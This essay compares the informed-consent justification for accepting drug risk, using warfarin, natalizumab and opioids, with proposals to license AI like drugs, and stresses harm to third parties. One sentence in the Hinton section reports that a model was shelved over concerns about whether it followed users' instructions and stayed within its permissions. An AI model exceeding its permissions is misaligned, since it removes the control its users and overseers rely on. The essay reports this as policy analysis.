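# Informed Consent and Third-Party Harm: Accepting Risk from Drugs and from AI

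## Drug approval, residual risk and the proposals to approve AI the same way

Regulators approve medicines that will injure some of the people who take them. Part of the usual justification is informed consent, meaning a competent person's voluntary agreement to a risk they adequately understand and are free to refuse. The patient who might suffer the side effect is also the one who hopes to get better, and that patient has been told about the risk and can decline the drug.

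Several researchers and public figures want governments to approve AI in roughly the same way as drugs, with no release until a regulator has examined the evidence. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made the case again in October 2026. Unlike most medicines, however, AI systems can harm people who never used them and were never asked to accept the risk.

### The risk that remains

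Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have taken all the precautions they are going to take. A careful driver who wears a seat belt, keeps to the speed limit and has the brakes checked may still crash. The driver could lower the risk further by never going faster than a bicycle, but almost nobody does, because the journey would take too long. The amount of residual risk therefore depends partly on which precautions people choose not to take. Some of that risk can fall on people who did not make the choice, such as a pedestrian who could be hit by the car and gains nothing from the journey.

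Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, carries a residual risk of serious bleeding. Doctors prescribe it to people with certain irregular heartbeats, who can develop clots that travel to the brain and cause strokes. It also makes any bleeding harder to stop, so doctors test patients' blood regularly, adjust the dose and warn about other medicines that strengthen the effect. Some patients still bleed seriously, and a few of them die. Better monitoring reduces the number, but no dose prevents clots without some risk of bleeding, because both effects come from the same mechanism.

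Drug regulators ask whether a drug's benefits are worth the remaining risk. If they demanded zero risk, they would have to ban warfarin, and more people would have strokes. The benefit and the risk of warfarin fall on the same person, who is less likely to have a stroke but may suffer a bleed.

### How a drug reaches a patient in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces pre-market approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it sufficient. The company runs and pays for the tests. It starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. The trials can begin if the FDA does not object and an ethics board agrees.

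Clinical trials usually run in three phases. In the first, about 20 to 100 volunteers, often healthy, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and watch for early harms. The second involves up to several hundred people who have the disease. In the third, researchers typically give the drug to between 300 and 3,000 patients and compare them with others who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Everyone in these trials has agreed to take part and can leave. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 may well not appear among 3,000, so part of the residual risk is still unknown when the drug goes on sale.

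The company then submits its results, and the FDA's reviewers make a benefit-risk assessment, judging whether the product's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for its intended use. They consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how large and how certain the benefit looks, and whether anything can reduce the risks. Reviewers can't weigh the harms without knowing what the drug is for and which patients will take it. Hair loss and repeated vomiting may be tolerable in a drug that extends the lives of people with cancer, but would prevent the approval of a hay fever remedy.

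An approved drug comes with a label, which lists the approved uses, the doses, the known side effects and the people who should avoid the drug. The most serious warnings appear in a black box at the top. The label is written mainly for prescribers, who know details about the individual patient that a regulator cannot, such as a history of stomach ulcers or a second medicine that reacts badly with the first. A prescriber may decide against an approved drug, or may legally prescribe it for a use that the FDA never assessed. The patient can then accept the prescription, refuse it, or start the course and stop partway through.

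The FDA thus decides whether companies may offer the drug to a population, but its approval does not require anyone to take it. Each patient decides whether the risk is worth taking in their own case. Many patients understand or remember little of what their doctors tell them, and the next section discusses how much their decisions can justify given that limitation.

### Models, agents and the people around them

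A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many different products, such as ones that draft letters, write software or answer customers' complaints. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, uses the older term "foundation model" for much the same thing. Its paper *Safe before sale* (2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as its main example. Later systems have overtaken GPT-4, but the paper also describes a risk in the structure of the industry that still applies. When thousands of products depend on one model, a single fault can spread to all of them.

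An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent with access to an email account and a company credit card can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. The recipient of an agent's email may not know that a machine sent it.

The developer is the company that makes the model or system. The user is the person or organisation that chooses to use it. A third party, or non-user, is someone exposed to a product's risks who did not take, use, deploy or make it. Suppose a property company runs an agent to screen applicants for its flats. The company is the user, and the firm that built the system is the developer. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects as a bad payer is a third party. She is also the risk-bearer, the person who suffers the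 harm if it occurs.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, made a similar distinction in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It reserved "users" for the organisations that procure AI systems and called the people those organisations use them on "subjects". AI Now argued that rules on honest marketing to the buyer are not enough, because employers, banks and public agencies tend to have much more power than the people they assess. A property company, for example, may be fully informed about a screening system that treats applicants badly and still be happy with it.

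That distinction breaks the pattern of the drug case, in which the patient both chooses the product and takes it. But it does not cover everyone at risk from AI. The rejected applicant is a subject because the company meant to use its system on her, and it knows her name. If an agent working on somebody's routine task damages the computer network of an unconnected hospital, nobody meant to use the system on the hospital's patients. They are third parties too, and they are harder to warn or consult because nobody could have listed them beforehand.

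Many uses of AI resemble taking a medicine. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and acts on a wrong answer chose the product, hoped to benefit from it and suffers the harm. Comparing that person to a patient is fair, though in both cases people may not fully understand the risks they accept. The comparison is harder to defend when AI harms people who did not choose to use it.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

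Hinton set out his version on 6 October 2026, on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He pointed out that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and he thought AI companies should face at least as much. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, compares the proposal with OpenAI's recent decision to shelve its latest model after tests raised concerns about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, but Hinton's scheme would require it to satisfy somebody outside the company.

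Hinton draws on the drug model mainly for its burden of proof. Today developers release AI systems and the public finds out what is wrong with them; he wants developers to show before release that a system is safe enough. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, he had come across the idea at a closed briefing for US senators. He does not want AI development to stop, and he compares good regulation to a steering wheel more than to a brake. He also rejects the suggestion that AI systems should regulate one another. He thinks they may help with testing, but that people should keep the judgement about values. This leaves open which people should judge, and the interview did not cover how a regulator would weigh benefits to users against harm to others.

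The idea is much older than this interview. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, arguing that opaque software resembles a complex drug whose workings nobody fully understands. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems and set tests for them to pass before release. That year, the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a government licence for the wide deployment of frontier models, the most capable of their time. The two fullest studies of the analogy followed soon afterwards. They date from an earlier generation of AI, but they examine the analogy in far more detail than a podcast allows.

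The Ada Lovelace Institute based its 2023 paper on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It drew more on the FDA's regulation of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category of device, than on the regulation of drugs. It borrowed a series of approval gates at which the developer must prove its case, the regulator's power to inspect a company's data, and the regulator's duty to monitor products after they are sold. It recommended one gate before a foundation model goes on the market, where independent auditors would examine the model, and a second for particular products in high-risk fields.

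The institute acknowledged the limits of the comparison. Compliance costs could entrench the biggest companies, and a regulator that depends on industry for expertise may end up serving it. The deepest difficulty is that the FDA assesses a product in a narrow context, which a foundation model does not have. The benefit-risk assessment needs an intended use and a population to go with it, and a model that both helps students and screens tenants has neither in the required sense.

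The AI Now Institute gathered former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to study the FDA, and afterwards called an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor". It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it concluded that approval before sale is potentially the strongest point at which to intervene. A company that cannot sell without permission has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas the FDA has noticeably less power once a drug is in use. AI Now thought approval suits specific applications best, because an evaluator can say what the product is for. It saw a possibly intractable problem with approving the underlying model, since nobody can list in advance all the harms to test for, and it suggested looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to a whole system.

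AI Now has the stronger argument on this point, at least if the aim is to weigh benefit against risk. An evaluator can ask whether a tenant-screening system is accurate enough to justify the applicants it will wrongly reject, and can identify who those applicants are likely to be, but has no comparable question to ask about a general-purpose model as such. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute had a good reason for wanting approval at the level of the model, because a fault there reaches every product built on it, and the makers of those products may be unable to find or repair it. A regulator could well need to approve both the model and the products. Approval of the model would then be a test for particular dangers, not a benefit-risk assessment in the FDA's sense.

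AI Now also took from the drug model the requirement to prove that a product works, which Hinton's emphasis on safety tends to obscure. American drug companies have had to show that their products are effective as well as safe since 1962. AI Now reasoned that AI will always carry some potential for harm, so a regulator has to judge whether the benefits outweigh it, and needs evidence of the benefits to do so. It wanted developers to account for benefits to society and not just profit or growth. This demand is sensible, but it makes the overall judgment harder. A drug's benefits and side effects fall on the same patients. If an AI system instead benefits a property company and harms the people the company turns away, a net benefit gives those people no obvious reason to be satisfied.

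### The American government's hesitation

For a few weeks in 2026, the idea looked close to becoming US policy. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was studying an order that would let developers release new models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The concern was cyberattacks, particularly after Anthropic's model Mythos. Other officials resisted, and Tech Policy Press reported that the administration rewrote the draft to forbid mandatory licensing.

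On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order in which he asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The scheme is voluntary and, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. A month later, the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in an interview, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

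The process was less orderly in practice. PYMNTS also noted that the government had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos and had delayed an OpenAI release. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the government might in effect have created an FDA for AI, and a bad one, because no outsider knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secrecy may be defensible when the tests concern cyberweapons, but it leaves people at risk and those advising them with nothing like a drug label to read.

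Critics object more broadly that any such regime causes deaths through delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues this from the history of beta blockers, and a later section takes it up. Even if the critics are wrong, and a competent regulator could test AI systems thoroughly, publish its findings and reject the bad ones, some risk would remain, as it does with warfarin. The FDA can leave the final decision about that risk to the patient, who bears it, whereas an AI regulator could leave it to the property company or whoever runs the agent, when the people who may get hurt are someone else.

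The Ada Lovelace Institute came closest to filling this gap. It proposed that companies tell affected people which model a product uses and whether they can opt out or ask for a human alternative. That might give the woman applying for a flat something like a patient's choice, if other landlords offer flats without the same system. Patients at the hospital whose network goes down would get no such notice and would have nothing to opt out of. This leaves open what justifies accepting the remaining risk when the person at risk has not chosen the product.

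## What a patient's consent justifies and what it does not

Someone who takes warfarin and suffers a serious bleed has usually agreed to that risk. A competent adult may also refuse a treatment that every doctor in the hospital recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this is odd, since it gives one person without medical training a veto over many experts. It is less clear whether a patient's agreement makes a dangerous drug acceptable or answers only one of several objections to prescribing it.

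### The elements of consent

Bioethicists commonly divide informed consent into five elements. The doctor discloses the relevant facts, and the patient understands them. The patient is competent, meaning able to understand such facts and make a decision, and decides voluntarily, without threats or manipulation. The patient then authorises the treatment by some outward act, such as signing a form or letting a nurse give an injection.

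Doctors cannot disclose everything, so courts have had to decide which facts they must mention. The standard might be what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. American courts have largely moved away from medical convention. The UK Supreme Court did the same in 2015, in a case brought by Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not told her that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. Jackson (2021) explains in *Challenging the Comparison in Montgomery Between Patients and ‘Consumers Exercising Choices’* that doctors must now disclose a risk if they should realise that their patient would probably care about it. In return, the judges wanted the law to treat patients as adults "accepting responsibility for the taking of risks affecting their own lives".

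Consent to a clinical trial differs from consent to treatment, even when the drug is the same. A doctor prescribes a drug because it will probably help the patient, whereas a researcher gives it to learn something that will help later patients. Bromwich and Rid observe in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?* (2014) that trials therefore expose people to risk mainly for the benefit of others. Some participants also benefit, but a participant may be randomly assigned to the placebo group. In the main trial of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, about a third of the 942 participants were assigned to receive placebo infusions for two years, although other approved drugs existed. According to *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing document by FDA reviewers, the company followed ethical guidance that required participants to know about those drugs.

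Many trial participants assume that the researchers are choosing a treatment for their individual good, an error known as the therapeutic misconception, and they overestimate what they will gain. The argument for accepting drug risk is stronger for ordinary treatment, where the patient takes the drug for their own benefit.

### The argument from consent

Suppose a drug will injure some of the patients who take it. The argument for letting doctors prescribe it anyway has four premises:

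1. The person at risk from the drug is the person who expects to benefit from it.
2. That person knows the material risks, meaning those that could reasonably affect the decision.
3. That person can refuse the drug at a tolerable cost.
4. A regulator has found the drug worth its risks for some group of patients.

So doctors may prescribe the drug, and patients may take it, despite the residual risk.

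When the same person receives a drug's benefits and bears its risks, nobody has to weigh one person's recovery against another's injury. Patients can weigh the benefits and risks by their own standards, so a violinist may reasonably refuse a drug that causes hand tremors even though a retired accountant would take it. If the benefit went to someone else, as it does when a landlord's software rejects an applicant, the patient's own judgment would no longer be enough to justify the risk.

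What a patient has agreed to depends on which risks he knew about. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) describes a man who signs a form for prostate surgery without learning that it will make him sterile. He has agreed to the operation, but the surgeon can't say that he accepted sterility. When a patient doesn't know the risks, his signature shows little more than that he wants to get better.

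The freedom to refuse matters because a person can understand a treatment's risks and benefit from it without having chosen it, as when a soldier is ordered to take a vaccine. It also protects patients whose circumstances or values differ from those the regulator had in mind. The consequences of refusing must be tolerable, because the freedom would be worthless if a hospital discharged anyone who turned down a drug.

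Patients need the regulator's finding because they can't run a trial on several thousand people or inspect the manufacturer's data themselves. Without a trustworthy assessment, they would be choosing largely on the seller's word, and some would agree to drugs that nobody had good reason to take.

### Natalizumab and a one-in-a-thousand risk

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, shows how much each premise can justify. It treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. Most patients have relapses, when symptoms such as weakness or blurred vision flare up and then partly recede, and many become steadily more disabled. A monthly infusion of natalizumab makes it harder for white blood cells to pass from the blood into the brain. In the first year of the main trial, the annual relapse rate was 0.74 on placebo and 0.25 on natalizumab. Older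 drugs reduced relapses by only about 30%. The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, based on one-year results from this trial and a second one.

In February 2005, natalizumab's manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported that two trial participants with MS had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. PML comes from the JC virus, which at least half of adults carry without symptoms but which can become dangerous when the immune system is weak. Natalizumab probably makes it harder for immune cells to clear the virus from the brain, so its benefit and its harm have the same source, as with warfarin. Biogen Idec withdrew the drug on 28 February, after about 7,000 patients had received it outside the trials.

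The company then reviewed everyone who had taken natalizumab in trials and found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease. Three cases among roughly 3,000 people gave an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, but with so few cases, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.2 to almost 3 per 1,000. Karl Kieburtz, the chair of the FDA's advisory committee, also cautioned that the trials had included fairly young people whose MS was not too severe, the Sun Journal reported.

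By then, the company had two years of trial results. Disability had worsened in 29% of the placebo group and 17% of the natalizumab group. So for every 1,000 patients who took the drug, about 120 avoided a worsening within two years, and about one developed PML. The two figures do not cover exactly the same patients or period, but they allow a rough comparison of benefit and risk.

The comparison makes natalizumab look better than it should in some respects. A patient's disability counted as worse after a lasting rise of about one point on a ten-point scale, which is much less serious than a typical case of PML. The control group received a placebo, but a patient who declined natalizumab outside the trial could take one of the older drugs. In the second trial, all the patients were already taking an older drug, an interferon. Adding natalizumab prevented disability from worsening in only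 about 60 of every 1,000 patients, and both of the MS patients with PML had been in that trial. The FDA reviewers called the benefit in preventing disability "modest". They noted that many people with MS have a fairly mild disease, and that it was unclear for which patients the risk would be acceptable.

The FDA put the question to its advisory committee at a two-day hearing in March 2006. Wray reported in *PR View* that more than 40 patients came, mostly to ask for natalizumab back. Public testimony lasted three hours, and BioWorld reported that nearly every patient or relative who spoke described improvements on the drug. Pamela Clark, who had travelled from Salt Lake City at her own expense, said that patients understood the risks of experimental drugs, and added, "But we also understand the risks of doing nothing." Another patient, Heather Smith, said each person with MS had the right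 to make an informed choice.

There was opposition too. The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML, attended the hearing. The doctor of a patient who had died called her enrolment in a natalizumab trial "incomprehensible", because nobody had clearly established that she had MS. If he was right, she may have taken the risk without having the disease the drug was meant to treat, and a consent form could not have made that risk reasonable.

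The patients who testified were not a random sample. Many had taken natalizumab, felt better and then lost access to it, and people who had done badly on it had less reason to travel. But those who testified were unusually well informed about the danger, and their views carried weight. In *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014), the FDA official Robert Temple later recalled "powerful personal testimony" from patients who knew that the drug could kill them.

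The committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back and 7 to 5 to let patients take it as their first MS treatment, according to FDAnews' *PANEL RECOMMENDS RETURNING TYSABRI TO MARKET*. The FDA was more cautious: it let natalizumab return in June 2006, but generally only for patients for whom another MS drug had not worked or who could not tolerate one, and it told doctors not to combine the drug with other MS treatments. Patients had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH, which allowed only registered prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres to supply the drug. They had a brain scan before starting treatment, and doctors had to examine them three months and six months into it, then every six months.

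The FDA also required patients to discuss the drug with a doctor, understand its risks and benefits, and agree to the programme's rules before treatment. In its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the FDA warned patients that nobody could predict who would get PML and that it had no known cure. The agency also said it did not know whether taking natalizumab alone would lower the risk, or whether taking it for longer would raise it.

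An article published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2006), a free-market advocacy group, argued that patients and their doctors should weigh the risk of natalizumab, not officials with nothing at stake. It stressed that no patient with confirmed MS and a healthy immune system had developed PML on natalizumab alone. That was true at the time, but two such patients in Europe developed PML in 2008. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* reports 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients by February 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports that the worldwide figure had reached 3.43 per 1,000 by February 2024. Around 70% or more of patients with PML now survive, often with lasting disability.

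Individual patients' risks also differed greatly from the average. A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus can now distinguish people at very low risk from those at high risk. Glenn and colleagues put the risk at 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative, and at 1 in 113 for patients with high antibody levels who have taken the drug for two to four years. *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab*, a study by researchers in 36 European hospitals, estimates an even wider range, from below 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 50. The patients at lowest risk in that study had low antibody levels and frequent relapses, so some of those with the most to gain from the drug also faced the least risk.

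The patients who returned to natalizumab in 2006 therefore accepted a risk that nobody had measured properly. Their consent was still valid on the usual view, because philosophers generally accept that a person can give informed consent when science is at an early stage. Bromwich and Rid argue that researchers should disclose what they know they don't know, as the FDA did. The antibody test has since made a better kind of consent possible, because patients can consider something closer to their own risk. Biogen, as the company is now called, still supplies the drug in the United States only through TOUCH. It tells patients in *Safety considerations* that the risk is at most 0.7%, based on eight years of American data, and 0.01% for those without the antibodies.

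### Measuring the risk that patients will accept

Forty people at a hearing can't show what MS patients in general would accept. Researchers try to measure this with patient-preference studies, often discrete-choice experiments, in which each person chooses repeatedly between two imaginary treatments. One might prevent more relapses but carry a higher chance of a fatal side effect. By varying the treatments' features, researchers can estimate from the choices how much weight people give to each feature.

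They can then calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the level at which the side effect cancels out the benefit. In the simplest version, this is the value of the benefit divided by the value lost for each unit of added risk. If people's choices imply that a benefit is worth three points and that each additional 1 in 1,000 chance of death subtracts one point, the maximum acceptable risk is 3 in 1,000. At any higher risk, the average person would prefer to go without the drug.

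F. Reed Johnson and colleagues used this method with 651 MS patients in *Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences* (2009). The imaginary treatments differed in the number of relapses, the time before the disease got worse, and the risks of PML, liver failure and leukaemia. Patients cared most about delaying progression. On average, they would accept a 0.38% annual risk (3.8 in 1,000) of death or severe disability from PML in return for a fall in relapses from four to one and an increase in the time to progression from three years to five. That risk is well above the estimate that the advisory committee had used in 2006.

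Some patients have since faced a higher risk than that. *PML risk estimates per 1,000 patients in anti-JC virus antibody positive patients*, a table from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, gives the risk by year of treatment. For patients with high antibody levels who have never taken drugs that suppress the immune system, it rises from 0.2 per 1,000 in the first year to 3 in the third, 7 in the fourth and 10 in the sixth. On those figures, such a patient would pass the average limit in the fourth year. The comparison is loose because the table includes PML cases that leave people with milder problems, and the benefit in the survey was not exactly natalizumab's. Still, it suggests that patients should reconsider their consent as treatment goes on.

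Regulators can use studies of patients' preferences to judge whether a product is worth its risks for some group. In 2015, the FDA approved an obesity implant that had missed its main weight-loss target in a trial, partly because a survey had found that some patients would accept its risks for the weight they could expect to lose. But an average preference doesn't establish that any particular patient consents. If a woman would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of PML, a serious brain infection, other patients' willingness to accept a larger chance doesn't mean she has agreed to it.

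### The same argument in product liability law

American product liability law contains a rule with a similar structure. It appears in section 6(c) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of legal principles that courts may adopt or reject. For most products, someone who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. For prescription drugs and medical devices, section 6(c) instead treats a design as defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew the product's risks and benefits "would not prescribe the drug or medical device for any class of patients".

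Natalizumab would pass this test easily, because reasonable neurologists prescribe it to people with active MS, especially those without the antibodies. Its design would not be defective even if someone with mild MS and high antibody levels took it and developed PML. That patient would need a different complaint, such as a poor warning from the company or a careless decision by the neurologist. The drafters expected labels and prescribers to get each drug to the right people, and saw no reason to deprive one group of a useful drug because it was wrong for another.

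This protects the fourth premise of the argument from consent, which concerns a benefit to some group of patients. Section 6(c) does not mention the patient's own agreement. Patients are involved indirectly, through the duty to warn. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer usually meets that duty by informing the prescriber, who is supposed to inform the patient.

The Nebraska Supreme Court rejected section 6(c) in 2000, partly because a company could escape responsibility for a drug's design by pointing to one group the drug helped, even if it was unreasonably dangerous for others who took it. The objection is a good one if prescribers choose patients poorly, but prescribers who choose well should seldom give the drug to people for whom it is too dangerous.

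### Patients who misunderstand, and patients who cannot refuse

Studies suggest that many patients do not understand the risks they consent to. Bromwich and Rid cite an interview study in which 63 of 263 people taking part in clinical research said it carried no risk. In 14 of the 23 studies in one literature review, at most half of the participants could name or recognise a trial's risks and side effects. Some of this research may have tested memory instead of understanding, since a person can weigh a risk sensibly and forget its name a few months later.

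Jackson finds a similar pattern in research on consumers, who routinely ignore or misread the information that companies must give them. Educated people do this too, and about 80% of people are slightly too optimistic about the future. Unlike consumers, patients can talk to a professional who must put their interests first. But doctors in several specialties told the UK's General Medical Council that they did not have time to tailor this conversation to each patient.

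Some philosophers reply that patients do not need to understand everything, and that a doctor who explained the risks clearly may have done enough even if the patient didn't listen. Dougherty partly agrees. He uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in which officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian gets hurt taking a short cut through the site. The officials can point to the pedestrian's choice only if it did not result from their own failure to publicise the danger. Similarly, a doctor can't rely on consent that resulted from a failure to disclose. But Dougherty also thinks that consent can be invalid when the patient was in too poor a position to decide, even if the doctor could have done nothing more to help.

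I would put less weight on whether the doctor is to blame. A doctor who explains natalizumab well has treated the patient fairly, which can protect the doctor from a complaint about disclosure. But if the patient believes that PML is a kind of headache, their choice is not evidence of whether the drug is worth the risk to them.

A dying person can validly consent to a dangerous treatment. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree, and a disease is not a threat from the doctor. But refusing is hardly tolerable when the alternative is death, so the freedom to refuse does less than usual to justify the treatment. The main justification is then that the treatment offers the patient the best available chance. Sellers can also take advantage of people who feel unable to say no. Desperate patients therefore have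 a particular need for an honest assessment of the drug, even though they are often the ones asking regulators not to intervene.

Young children can't consent, so their parents decide for them, although the parents will not suffer the side effects. Doctors still treat children's leukaemia with drugs that can damage the heart. The main justification is that the same child stands to be cured, though the parents' duty to act in the child's interests also matters. Regulators are much stricter about research that offers the child no such benefit. In the United States, they generally allow healthy children to take part in a study only if the risk is minimal, even if the parents would accept more. Adults can volunteer for considerably riskier studies.

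Even competent adults depend heavily on the prescriber, who decides which drugs to suggest and how to describe them. Most doctors use this influence well, but Jackson mentions one who lost his registration for putting his financial interests above his patients', after misleading a patient about experimental eye surgery. When a patient understands little, a good prescriber's skill can provide protection that the patient's consent does not. For example, a neurologist who sees a high antibody result can recommend another drug, whether or not the patient knows what the number means.

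### When willing patients are not enough

Regulators sometimes refuse drugs that informed patients want. In 2011, the FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer, although women had testified at a public hearing that it was keeping them alive. Trials since the approval had not shown that it helped patients live longer, and it could cause severe bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or intestines. Some of those women may have been right about their own cases, but the FDA had no way to identify which patients the drug would help. Avastin remained on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer.

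Patients' groups have argued that dying people should not need a regulator's permission to take unapproved drugs. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients had no fundamental constitutional right to drugs still in testing, but Congress partly sided with the patients in 2018. Under the Right to Try Act, a person with a life-threatening illness who has run out of approved options does not need the FDA's permission to take a drug that has completed only the first phase of trials, though the company may refuse to supply it. For this small group, Congress let informed consent and a doctor's support replace most of the regulator's assessment.

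A patient's right to refuse a drug does not give them a right to receive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about transplants. A patient who wants the next available kidney and fully understands the operation still has no right to jump the queue. Drug regulators also have other patients to consider. If companies could sell any drug to anyone willing to sign a form, they would have much less reason to run the trials that make informed consent possible.

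Valid consent, as Dougherty defines it, releases someone from a duty. A surgeon who operates without consent wrongs the patient. Consent removes that wrong, but it does not give the surgeon a reason to operate. If a healthy man asked a surgeon to remove one of his kidneys for no purpose, the surgeon could believe he meant it and still have good grounds to decline. The main reason to accept natalizumab's risks is that the drug keeps many people from becoming more disabled. A patient's consent makes it permissible to pursue that benefit by treating that patient.

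John Stuart Mill, who wrote that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", might have wanted consent to justify more. Adults may climb dangerous mountains without an agency deciding whether the benefits outweigh the risks. But climbers can judge much of the danger for themselves, while patients rely on tests that the drug's seller ran. Mill's view is more persuasive about what counts as a benefit. Whether fewer relapses are worth a 1 in 1,000 chance of PML depends on what a person cares about, and a well-informed patient is usually the best judge. So a patient's choice is also evidence that the drug is worth taking in that case, provided the patient was informed and did not just sign an unread form.

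A patient who understood natalizumab well when she chose it and later developed PML could not complain that her doctors had imposed the risk on her. She could still complain if the company had concealed earlier cases or if her neurologist had ignored her blood test. She could accept the risk only for herself, which matters because some drugs injure people other than the patient.

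## Drugs that harm people who never took them

In 2009, the FDA received reports of small children who developed enlarged genitals and early pubic hair after touching the skin of adults who were using testosterone gel. Some of these adults had not followed the instructions on the label. The FDA responded with a boxed warning and a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of safety measures that a manufacturer must run in addition to the ordinary label. According to the US National Academies' report *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), this was the first REMS meant only to protect someone other than the patient.

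Those children had nothing to gain from the gel, no warning and no chance to refuse, so the argument from consent did not apply to them. The FDA treats such people as a special case. Its *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) says the agency considers effects on others "in certain circumstances", and gives infectious diseases and controlled substances as examples.

Regulators have responded in four ways to drugs that harm people who never took them. They have counted the harm in the benefit-risk assessment, restricted who can get the drug, given patients duties towards other people, or left the problem to another body. They have used more than one of these approaches for most such drugs.

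### Opioids: counting the harm to outsiders

Opioid painkillers reach people other than the patient when relatives find leftover tablets, or when somebody sells or steals them. An adult who buys the tablets has chosen to take them, though without a doctor's advice, but a two-year-old who finds one under the sofa and swallows it is too young to understand the risk or consent to it.

*Intoxication in Children From Opioids Prescribed to Family Members* (Finkelstein, Komjáthiné Szépligeti and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk at home using Danish national registers. The study compared 2,000 people under 20 who had suffered opioid poisoning with about 20,000 others of the same age and sex. The odds of poisoning were nearly three times higher if a parent or sibling had filled an opioid prescription in the previous three months. For children under 13, they were nearly seven times higher. Families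 that need painkillers may differ from other families, but the odds were still 2.2 times higher when the comparison was with young people whose relatives had received anti-inflammatory painkillers instead.

However, only 16% of the poisoned young people had a relative with a recent opioid prescription. Even if the prescriptions caused the entire difference, they would account for only about a tenth of the poisonings. Most of those poisoned were 17 or older, and many probably got opioids elsewhere.

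Adults in the household face some risk too. *Association of Household Opioid Availability With Opioid Overdose* (Hendricks, El Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2023) followed 1.7 million adults in Oregon. Its estimates work out to about 2 overdoses a year per 1,000 people when nobody in the household had a recent opioid prescription, about 3 when only somebody else did, and about 11 for people who had filled a prescription themselves. The patient therefore seems to carry most of the added risk, but not all of it. These figures include overdoses of illegal opioids, so part of the difference may reflect households where drug use was already common. *Association of Postsurgical Opioid Refills for Patients With Risk of Opioid Misuse* found that relatives' risk of misuse rose with each refill after an operation, with no clear increase when the patient filled only the first prescription. This dose pattern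 makes a causal link more plausible.

In 2016, the FDA asked the National Academies how it should weigh such harms. Their committee recommended that the FDA consider effects on the patient's household and community, including crime and unemployment, as well as the diversion of tablets and the market for illegal opioids. Drugs can replace one another in that market, which makes the net effect of an approval hard to calculate. The committee said that approving an opioid expected to cause 500 overdose deaths a year might be excellent policy if it prevented 5,000 deaths from other opioids. Conversely, after OxyContin's manufacturer made the tablets harder to crush in 2010, many users moved to heroin. The economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power later estimated that each death prevented from prescription opioids was replaced by one from heroin.

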